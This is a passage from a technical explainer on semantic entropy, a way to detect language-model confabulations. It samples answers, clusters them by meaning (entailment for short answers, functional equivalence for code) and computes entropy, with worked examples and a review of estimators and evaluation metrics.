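# Semantic entropy for language model outputs, from short answers to generated code

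## Uncertainty about meaning rather than wording

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. To compute it, one gives the model the same prompt several times, groups the responses that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the responses are spread over the groups. Semantic entropy is low when nearly all the responses fall into one group and high when they are scattered over many. A high value is a reason to doubt the answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* for short answers to factual questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it as a detector of false answers on several model families and subjects. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to computer programs, grouping responses that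 do the same thing when run.

A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, and often there is no reference answer to compare them with. Semantic entropy is practical in these cases because it requires no reference answer and no further training of the model, though it does require some probability theory.

### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and the response so far. The software running the model draws a token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the response, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draws more varied, and lowering it makes them more repetitive. Each complete response is called a sample,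 and running the same prompt again may well produce a different one.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for a response, $s_i$ for its $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has probability 0.504, the product of the three. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no larger than one, so long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token was likely. At 0.95 per token, a 5-token response has probability 0.77 and a 200-token response has probability 0.000035. Because these products get so small, software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying. A low probability for one response therefore tells us little, since it may only mean that the response is long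 or that the same thing can be said in many ways.

What matters more is how the probability spreads over all the possible responses, and entropy puts a number on that spread:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s \mid x) \ln p(s \mid x)$$

The quantity $-\ln p$ is zero for an outcome that was certain and grows as the outcome becomes rarer, so one can read it as the surprise at seeing that outcome. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as it is here. It is zero if one response has all the probability. For $n$ possible responses, it is highest when they are all equally likely, and it then equals $\ln n$, which is 0.69 for two responses and 1.10 for three.

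### From strings to meanings

Entropy over responses treats any two different strings as different outcomes. This is a mistake for language, as Kuhn and colleagues show with two imaginary sets of responses to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Responses and their probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
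| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The model in the top row splits most of its probability between two cities, while the one in the bottom row gives most of it to two ways of saying Paris. The entropy over strings is the same for both because it depends only on the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, whose terms are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, for a total of 0.943. Grouping "Paris" and "It's Paris" turns the bottom row into a distribution over two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The terms are then 0.095 and 0.230, for a total of 0.325.

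The 0.618 difference between the two entropies is the uncertainty about how to phrase "Paris". It is the entropy of a five-to-four split between two wordings, multiplied by the 0.9 probability that the answer is Paris. In general, the entropy over strings equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. Merging responses that share a meaning therefore never raises the entropy, and the difference grows as the language allows more ways to phrase the same answer. A model that answers in full sentences would look uncertain on the string measure even if its answers always meant the same thing.

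To turn this into a definition, "means the same as" has to be an equivalence relation. Every response must be equivalent to itself; if $a$ is equivalent to $b$, then $b$ must be equivalent to $a$; and if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ must be equivalent to $c$. Any relation with these properties cuts a set into equivalence classes that do not overlap, so that each response sits in exactly one class. Mere resemblance would not do, since a chain of small rewordings can lead from a claim to its opposite, and it would then be unclear where one group stops and the next begins. With proper classes, the probability that the model expresses a given meaning $c$ is the sum over all the ways of expressing it:

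$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can evaluate this formula directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, and most real answers are longer than that. Kuhn and colleagues therefore estimate it in three steps, and every later version of the method keeps them:

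1. Sample: draw a handful of responses from the model for the same prompt.
2. Cluster: put responses with the same meaning together.
3. Compute: estimate the probability of each cluster and take the entropy.

A cluster is the set of samples that belong to the same equivalence class. An equivalence judge is whatever determines which samples belong together. For short answers, the judge is usually an entailment test, under which two responses are equivalent if each can be inferred from the other.

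### Programs that behave alike

When the response is a program, its "meaning" is what it does. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, illustrate this with a small exercise. The input is a list of strings, each fifteen characters long, which describe airline-style passenger records: ten characters of phone number, one for gender, two for age and two for the seat. The program must return the number of passengers older than 60. Here are two solutions, made up for illustration:

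```python
def count_a(details):
    count = 0
    for d in details:
        if int(d[11:13]) > 60:
            count += 1
    return count

def count_b(details):
    return sum(int(d[-4:-2]) >= 61 for d in details)
```

`count_a` loops over the list with a counter and finds the age by counting characters from the left. `count_b` has no counter, finds the age by counting from the right, and tests for "at least 61" instead of "more than 60". They share little text, but they return the same number for every list of proper records.

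Programs with similar text can also behave differently. Sharma and David show three programs for this exercise by codegen-6B-mono, a code model from Salesforce, that have nearly the same structure as a correct solution. Where the correct solution reads the age, each of the three reads different digits of the phone number, so they also disagree with one another. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. When they scored programs by textual overlap with a reference solution, programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved identically.

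The relation that matters for code is functional equivalence. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) treats a program $y$ as a function $f_y$ from inputs to outputs, and defines $y$ and $y'$ as functionally equivalent if $f_y(i) = f_{y'}(i)$ for every input $i$. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) requires the same outputs only on valid inputs, and under that definition `count_a` and `count_b` are equivalent. However, they read the age from different places in a malformed record of sixteen characters, so they count as two behaviours if such records are allowed as inputs. The definition therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, and the prompt for a real programming task does not always specify this.

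The definition above for programs is exact, whereas philosophers still dispute what the meaning of a sentence is, as Kuhn and colleagues concede in a footnote. The definition also gives an equivalence relation, because equality of outputs is one. The formula for semantic entropy stays the same, with $p(c \mid x)$ now the probability that the model writes a program with behaviour $c$.

No algorithm can decide functional equivalence for all pairs of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide a property that depends only on a program's behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The result for equivalence can also be shown directly. Suppose a checker could decide whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program $A$ and input $i$, we could write a program $T$ that runs $A$ on $i$, discards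 the result, and then returns the square of its own input. $T$ behaves like a program that squares numbers if $A$ stops on $i$, and never returns anything if $A$ runs forever. Checking whether $T$ is equivalent to a squaring program would therefore determine whether $A$ stops on $i$. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve this problem, called the halting problem, for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

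The theorem rules out a judge that is right about every pair of programs, but a judge could still be right about most of the pairs that a language model produces for a programming exercise. Researchers have built several judges of this kind. Some run the programs on a list of inputs, some analyze their possible paths up to a certain depth, and some ask another language model. All of them are approximations, and their mistakes directly affect the entropy.

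### Consistency as evidence of correctness

Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's responses are with one another in meaning. It doesn't check a response against the facts, or a program against its specification. Consistency is some evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than inconsistency is of error.

If only one meaning is a correct answer to a question, at most one cluster can be correct, so the share of correct responses cannot exceed the probability of the largest cluster. The model that answers Paris 50% of the time, Rome 40% and London 10% must be wrong at least half the time, and we can work this out without knowing the capital of France. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) proves a similar result for code, where the disagreement among a model's programs gives a lower bound on its error. Agreement does not give an upper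 bound, because samples that all fall in one cluster may all be right or all be wrong.

The measure is therefore particularly suited to detecting what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, a wrong answer that is also arbitrary because it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and at other times a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulation from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception, and from systematic failures of reasoning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a repeated error as self-consistent if the response the model produces by always taking the likeliest next token is wrong and all of a set of random samples (fifteen in that study) mean the same as that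 response. The estimated semantic entropy is then zero, because all the samples share one meaning. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

High entropy can also mislead when a question has more than one correct answer. If a model is asked several times to name a city in France and answers Lyon, Lille and Nice, its semantic entropy is high even though every answer is correct. Semantic entropy combines uncertainty that comes from the question itself (aleatoric) with uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge (epistemic), and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them.

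How good the evidence is in practice is therefore a matter for experiment, and an experiment needs a standard of correctness. For programs the standard is normally a set of unit tests, small checks that run the program on a given input and compare the output with the expected one. Chen and colleagues used tests of this sort to define pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over problems. If $c$ out of $n$ samples pass, they estimate it for one problem as

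$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$, and pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, reached 28.8% on a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, and with 100 samples per problem it found at least one passing program for 70.2% of them. Bouchard and colleagues took a single program per problem and measured pass@1 between 0.91, for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python exercises, and 0.21, for GPT-4o-mini on database queries. In all these figures, "correct" means that the program passed the tests, which doesn't guarantee that it is right on every input. Chen and colleagues' problems had an average of 7.7 tests each.

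Pass@1 measures the model's accuracy, so researchers need a different metric for the uncertainty score, and they mostly use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5. (The sentence that explains AUROC in Kuhn and colleagues' paper swaps "correct" and "incorrect".) Suppose three wrong responses have semantic entropies of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and two correct ones have 0.33 and 0. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct response, the wrong response has the higher entropy in four and the lower entropy in one. The remaining pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. It is below 1 only because of the wrong response with zero entropy, which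 is a self-consistent error.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not indicate what level of entropy should count as high or how many mistakes the model made. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a pass@1 of 0.91 on 1,055 Python problems, which left only about 95 wrong programs, and its AUROC depends on how those 95 rank against the rest. A score that ranks programs at random gets 0.5 whether the model solves 90% of the problems or 20%, so readers can compare AUROC between strong and weak models.

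## Sampling short answers and clustering them by entailment

The first two steps in computing semantic entropy require choosing how many answers to sample, at what temperature, and which equivalence judge will group them. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from question answering, and much of it from two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The model answers TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, while CoQA's questions are about a passage in the prompt.

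### How many samples, and at what temperature

If the model expresses a meaning with probability $p$, that meaning is absent from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. A meaning with a probability of 10% is missing from five samples 59% of the time, from ten samples 35% of the time and from twenty samples 12% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples per question on CoQA, using three sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. More than ten samples brought no significant improvement, and ten is still the usual number.

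Ten samples can miss rare meanings when a question has many possible answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) consider a simple distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest appears less than once in ten samples on average. However, when they drew 100 samples per question from real language models, the first ten generally gave the most information about the distribution of meanings.

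Detecting errors may take even fewer samples, since the score only has to rank scattered answers above concentrated ones. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), semantic entropy was no better with ten samples than with five on the same three models. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) draws more samples for harder questions, and it matched the AUROC of the 2024 *Nature* method with 59% of the samples.

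Sampling at a low temperature produces few alternatives to the most likely answer, while a high temperature makes the samples less often correct. Kuhn and colleagues measured both effects and found that the AUROC of semantic entropy peaked at a temperature of 0.5 on TriviaQA and CoQA. At 1.5, many of OPT's answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. At that temperature, the equivalence judge was right in only 61 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, and length-adjusted entropy over strings predicted errors better than semantic entropy.

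Later researchers have mostly used a temperature of 1, the only setting that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens become 0.69 and 0.31. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1, but they chose each token from only the 50 most likely, and among those from the most likely ones that together have 90% of the probability. This removes many of the improbable tokens that lead to nonsense. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. McCabe and colleagues also drew ten samples at temperature 1, without the restrictions, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the same number and temperature.

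Two experiments support the higher setting. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on TriviaQA:

| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The margins of error are around 0.05, so the table shows that 0.3 is too low but not which of the other values is best. *HACK* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1 on Mistral models and found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1. This conflicts with the 2023 result, probably because the kind of model is different. OPT was a plain text predictor, whereas chat models have had further training that tends to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, so sampling the alternatives requires a higher temperature. For a current chat model, 1 is the better default.

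The answer a user would see is usually generated separately from the ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues draw one more response at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and check that one for correctness. The uncertainty score and the answer it is meant to assess therefore come from different distributions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead takes the answer from the most probable cluster, and reports higher AUROC overall this way.

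### The bidirectional entailment algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues test whether two answers entail each other with an NLI model, a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Theirs is DeBERTa-large, a Microsoft model trained further on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with human labels. A bare answer such as "Paris" isn't a statement and entails nothing by itself, so they put the question in front of every answer before the comparison. The algorithm then runs as follows:

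1. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Ask the NLI model whether the old answer entails the new one, and then whether the new answer entails the old one.
3. If both labels are "entailment", add the sample to that cluster and go on to the next sample.
4. If not, try the next cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this sample.

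(The pseudocode in Kuhn and colleagues' paper leaves out the stop in step 3. Taken literally, it would also give every matched sample a cluster of its own.)

If equivalence is transitive, a new sample needs to be compared with only one member of each cluster, because an answer that means the same as one member means the same as all of them. Ten samples need all 45 pairwise comparisons if they all differ in meaning, at most 30 if they form four clusters, at most 17 if they form two, and nine if they all mean the same. Each comparison takes up to two runs of the NLI model. Real questions mostly need fewer comparisons than the maximum. OPT's ten answers to a TriviaQA question fell into 1.9 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Kuhn and colleagues add that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token from the main model, so clustering takes little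 time compared with sampling.

Some versions use the NLI model's probabilities instead of its labels. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions. This is slightly stricter than using the labels, because "entailment" can be the most likely of the three labels with a probability below 0.5.

### Six answers to one question

Suppose a model gives these six answers to the question "Where was Marie Curie born?"

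1. Warsaw.
2. She was born in Warsaw.
3. Warsaw, Poland.
4. In Poland.
5. Paris.
6. She was born in Paris.

We first assume that the equivalence judge makes no mistakes. Answer 1 starts a cluster, and answers 2 and 3 join it because "Warsaw" and "Warsaw, Poland" entail each other for anyone who knows where Warsaw is. Someone born in Warsaw was born in Poland, but someone born in Poland may have been born in Kraków, so the entailment runs only one way and answer 4 starts a second cluster. Answer 5 matches neither cluster and starts a third, which answer 6 joins. The algorithm makes eight of the 15 possible comparisons and produces clusters of three, one and two answers.

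Suppose the judge makes one mistake and accepts "Warsaw, Poland" and "In Poland" as equivalent, perhaps because both mention Poland. It still separates the two plain Warsaw answers from "In Poland". The relation is then no longer transitive, because answer 1 matches answer 3 and answer 3 matches answer 4, but answer 1 does not match answer 4. The clusters therefore depend on which answer comes first. In the table, the remaining answers follow in their original order, and each cluster's probability in the entropy calculation is its share of the six answers.

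| First answer drawn | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Warsaw) | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} | 1.01 |
| 3 (Warsaw, Poland) | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.64 |
| 4 (In Poland) | {3, 4}, {1, 2}, {5, 6} | 1.10 |

The same six answers and the same judge give three different entropies. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but write that it was not noticeable in practice, because most of the equivalences they inspected were clear-cut. But there is independent evidence that NLI models have this weakness. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) tested whether such models could chain two inferences and found that they did not do so consistently well.

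One remedy is to compare every pair of answers and put two in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them, as *HEDGE* (2025) does for answers to questions about images. The order then makes no difference, and the result in this example is always the one in the middle row. But a single wrong match can merge two clusters. Vague answers are the most likely to cause such merges, because a vague answer can match two specific answers that don't match each other.

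Even a judge that applies the test perfectly may separate answers that a reader would group together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes answered "1 October 1998", sometimes just "1998". The algorithm put these answers in different clusters, so the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation, although the exact day probably didn't matter to the person asking.

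Farquhar and colleagues use a looser test for some purposes, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. It would match "1998" with "1 October 1998", and "In Poland" with "Warsaw". But "In Poland" would also match "Kraków", which contradicts "Warsaw", so the test isn't transitive even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### How accurate the judges are

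*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clustering error. A judge can split answers that mean the same thing, which makes the model look less certain than it is, or merge answers with different meanings, which makes it look more certain.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled generations from each dataset and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). Clustering takes many such judgements. If ten answers all mean the same, the algorithm has to get nine comparisons right to put them in one cluster. At 92.7% accuracy, with independent errors, it would succeed only about half the time. Real errors probably concentrate on a few difficult pairs, so clustering should be more reliable than this on most questions and much less reliable on some. An audit cited in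 *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* put clustering accuracy on short factual questions at about 94%. The most common error was splitting wordy refusals to answer into separate clusters.

Accuracy also depends on how the model phrases its answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested an NLI judge on pairs of texts that were equivalent by construction, with 70 pairs at each of several levels of compression. The judge missed 2.9% of the equivalences at the lightest level, 28.6% at the second and 50% at the third. This is a reason to ask the model for a complete sentence, as Farquhar and colleagues do.

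A judge may not be necessary for answers of a word or two. *Anchor and Check* normally groups short answers by exact match after tidying up the text. Switching to a small NLI model on TriviaQA and a similar dataset lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. Of 200 checked pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% should clearly not have been merged, but the experiment did not establish that these errors caused the drop.

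A general-purpose language model can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first semantically entails the second. They chose it for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The prompt includes the question, and the model can draw on general knowledge, such as where Warsaw is. However, comparing ten answers can require 90 calls. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) avoids this by listing all the answers in one prompt and asking the model to give each a cluster number, ignoring expressions of doubt such as "I guess". Each answer gets exactly one number, which removes the need to reconcile conflicting pairwise judgements but leaves none to inspect when a cluster looks wrong.

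Embeddings take even less computation. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers count as equivalent if their lists are similar enough. Ten answers take ten runs of the embedding model, and comparing the lists is simple arithmetic. However, similar answers are not always equivalent. "Warsaw" and "Kraków" are similar answers to a question about a birthplace, but they contradict each other. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one answer entails another but not the reverse. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) combines the two approaches, using embeddings to find the texts most similar to each claim and running the entailment test only on those.

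McCabe and colleagues compared all three kinds of judge with human labels. They wrote prompts that produced 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and collected 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A human annotator then sorted the responses by meaning. The first two columns of results below cover questions whose responses had more than one meaning, and the last covers questions whose responses all had the same meaning. Pair agreement is the share of response pairs on which the judge's clusters agree with the annotator's. Mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

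| Judge | Pair agreement, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Pair agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| NLI model (a newer DeBERTa) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The cut-off is the largest distance at which two embeddings count as neighbours. At the strictest setting, embeddings do nearly as well as the other judges when the responses have several meanings, but their mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.27 as the cut-off loosens. Choosing a good cut-off requires hand-labelled clusters, which semantic entropy doesn't otherwise need. The NLI model and GPT-4o-mini perform about equally well, and McCabe and colleagues used the NLI model because it costs less. The NLI model seems the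 right default for short factual answers, with a language model for longer or more awkward ones. But the comparison uses only one small dataset, and it doesn't carry over to programs, which NLI models judge poorly.

### Longer answers, claim by claim

The algorithm doesn't work on whole paragraphs. Two biographies of the same person may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth, so neither entails the other. Almost every sample would get its own cluster, and the entropy would be close to its maximum whether or not the model knew the person's life well. Regenerating the text one sentence at a time doesn't help, because one version of a sentence may be about the person's family and the next about their profession.

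Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn the paragraph back into short questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer. It does this in two batches of three, because a single batch sometimes missed obvious aspects of the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the text that preceded the claim in its prompt.
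4. The three answers and the original claim are clustered, and the semantic entropy of the four is computed.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

They applied this to biographies by GPT-4 of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total. The judge was DeBERTa with the looser test, which compensates for its tendency to miss some equivalences. Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, they set a question's uncertainty to the maximum if more than half of its answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

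Farquhar and colleagues identify the questions as the main source of error, since some are not well aimed at the claim. Averaging across questions can also hide which detail is uncertain. Suppose that, for the invented claim "She moved to Vienna in 1921", three of the six questions ask where she moved and three ask when. If every answer about the place is Vienna, the entropy for those questions is zero. If the answers about the date are 1921, 1919 and 1923, then together with the original claim they form clusters of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04. The average is 0.52, the same score as a claim whose details are all moderately uncertain, although the model is consistent about the city and unsure only of the year. Splitting the paragraph into claims with one fact each avoids this problem.

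## Computing the entropy from the clusters

The entropy formula requires a probability for each cluster. The simplest estimate is the cluster's share of the samples, which gives discrete semantic entropy. If ten samples fall into clusters of seven, two and one, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the formula are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats. The highest possible score for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. For five samples it is 1.61, so scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable.

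The discrete score is also coarse. Ten samples allow only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, and the lowest score above zero is 0.33, for a nine-to-one split. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its true semantic entropy is 0.06, but the score from ten samples is either 0 or at least 0.33. However, the method needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable at the time.

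### Weighting clusters by likelihood

When token probabilities are available, they can replace the shares. The main estimator in the 2024 *Nature* paper adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses in each cluster and divides by the total for all the clusters seen:

$$\hat p(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

The entropy formula uses each cluster's estimated probability divided by the total for all clusters. The division is necessary because the sampled responses never cover every possible response, so their probabilities add up to less than one.

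*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must say whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The sampled answers are "george vi", with probability 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with probability 0.1 each. The two spellings of George VI form a cluster with probability 0.5, and the other three answers each have their own cluster. Dividing by the total, 0.8, gives estimates of 0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of the others, so the entropy is 1.07.

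Short answers often appear more than once among the samples, but the probability of each distinct answer should be counted only once. Suppose "Warsaw", "Kraków" and "Paris" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and appear seven times, twice and once. Counting each string once gives the correct entropy of 0.80. Adding the probability again for every sample gives totals of 4.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.35, because "Warsaw" is weighted by both its high probability and its high frequency. The formula as McCabe and colleagues print it sums over all the sampled responses, with no exception for duplicates.

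Likelihoods help most when a rare meaning turns up by chance. If the model with the 99% answer gives its 1% answer once in ten samples, the entropy is 0.33 when computed from shares and 0.06, the correct value, when computed from likelihoods. McCabe and colleagues saw this advantage in a few cases, but on average the two sets of cluster probabilities were almost identical, and neither version was clearly better at detecting wrong answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared the two versions on TriviaQA. For Meta's Llama-2-7b, the AUROC was 0.817 with likelihoods and 0.811 with shares. For a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, it was 0.786 with likelihoods and 0.795 with shares. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the discrete version is a reasonable default even when token probabilities are available.

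### The estimator in the 2023 paper

Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula, equation 4 in their paper:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

They describe it as an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, meaning that it would be right on average. This would be true if each $C_i$ were an independent draw from the distribution over meanings and its probability were known exactly, because entropy is the expected value of $-\ln p(c \mid x)$. A cluster with nine of the ten samples would then count nine times in the average. But the sum runs over distinct clusters, so each one counts once, no matter how many samples it contains. The results are very different even if we know the true probabilities:

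| Probabilities of the meanings | Semantic entropy | Equation 4 over distinct clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

Equation 4 reverses the order, giving the highest score to the most certain model as long as both meanings appear in the sample. For $k$ clusters whose probabilities sum to one, the entropy is at most $\ln k$, while the value from equation 4 is at least $\ln k$.

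The claim also fails because nobody knows $p(C_i \mid x)$. Adding up the probabilities of the sampled responses leaves out every other way of expressing the same meaning, so the sum is too small and its negative logarithm too large.

In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) report that the released code has the same problem. They found that it adds up the sequence probabilities in each cluster, does not rescale them to sum to one, and averages the negative logarithms over the distinct clusters.

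The 2023 score still predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. This is probably because an uncertain model produces more clusters, most of them improbable, and both effects raise the average. The number of clusters alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

Aichberger and colleagues compared the 2023 estimator with a corrected one that weights each cluster by its estimated probability. For the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the correction raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that the model answers in whole sentences, AUROC rose from 0.438, which is worse than chance, to 0.864.

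Not all of this gain necessarily comes from fixing the average. In an appendix, Aichberger and colleagues say that they got better results by rescaling the probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it. If $Z$ is the total probability of the sampled responses, this version of the formula equals

$$-\sum_k \hat p(C_k \mid x) \ln p(C_k \mid x) = -\sum_k \hat p(C_k \mid x) \ln \hat p(C_k \mid x) + \ln \frac{1}{Z}$$

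The extra term grows as the samples cover less of the model's distribution. In the Walton example $Z$ is 0.8, and the score rises from 1.07 to 1.30. The score no longer estimates semantic entropy alone, though the extra term may well carry useful information.

### Length normalisation

Because its probability is lower, a long response contributes more to equation 4, or to entropy over strings, than a short one whose tokens were equally certain. Length normalisation replaces the log-probability of a response with its average per token:

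$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Responses of 5 and 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 per token, then both get a value of 0.95.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. This is plausible when length depends mostly on phrasing. It is less plausible for trivia questions, whose correct answers are usually a word or a short phrase, because a longer answer may well be less certain. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. They attribute the difference to CoQA having both long and short answers, while TriviaQA's are nearly all very short.

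The normalised values are not probabilities, because they do not sum to one over all possible responses, and this affects how the estimator weighs clusters. Suppose a model's samples are the single token "Warsaw", with a probability of 0.5, and a ten-token sentence naming Paris, with a probability of 0.9 per token. The sentence has a probability of 0.35, so Warsaw gets 59% of the total. After length normalisation the values are 0.5 and 0.9, and Warsaw gets only 36%. The raw figure for Paris is probably too low, since it leaves out all the other sentences that name Paris. But averaging per token may not correct for this by the right amount, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that the technique has little theoretical justification. Discrete semantic entropy avoids the issue because it counts every sample equally, whatever its length. This is an even greater advantage for programs, which can run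 to hundreds of tokens.

### Errors from small samples

Discrete semantic entropy is a plug-in estimate, meaning it uses the observed share of samples in each cluster in place of the cluster's true probability. Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often, the true entropy is 0.69. An estimate from two samples is 0 when they agree and 0.69 when they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

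More samples reduce the error without removing it. For $n$ samples, the probability that belongs to meanings absent from the sample, known as the missing mass, has an expected value of

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,(1 - p(c \mid x))^n$$

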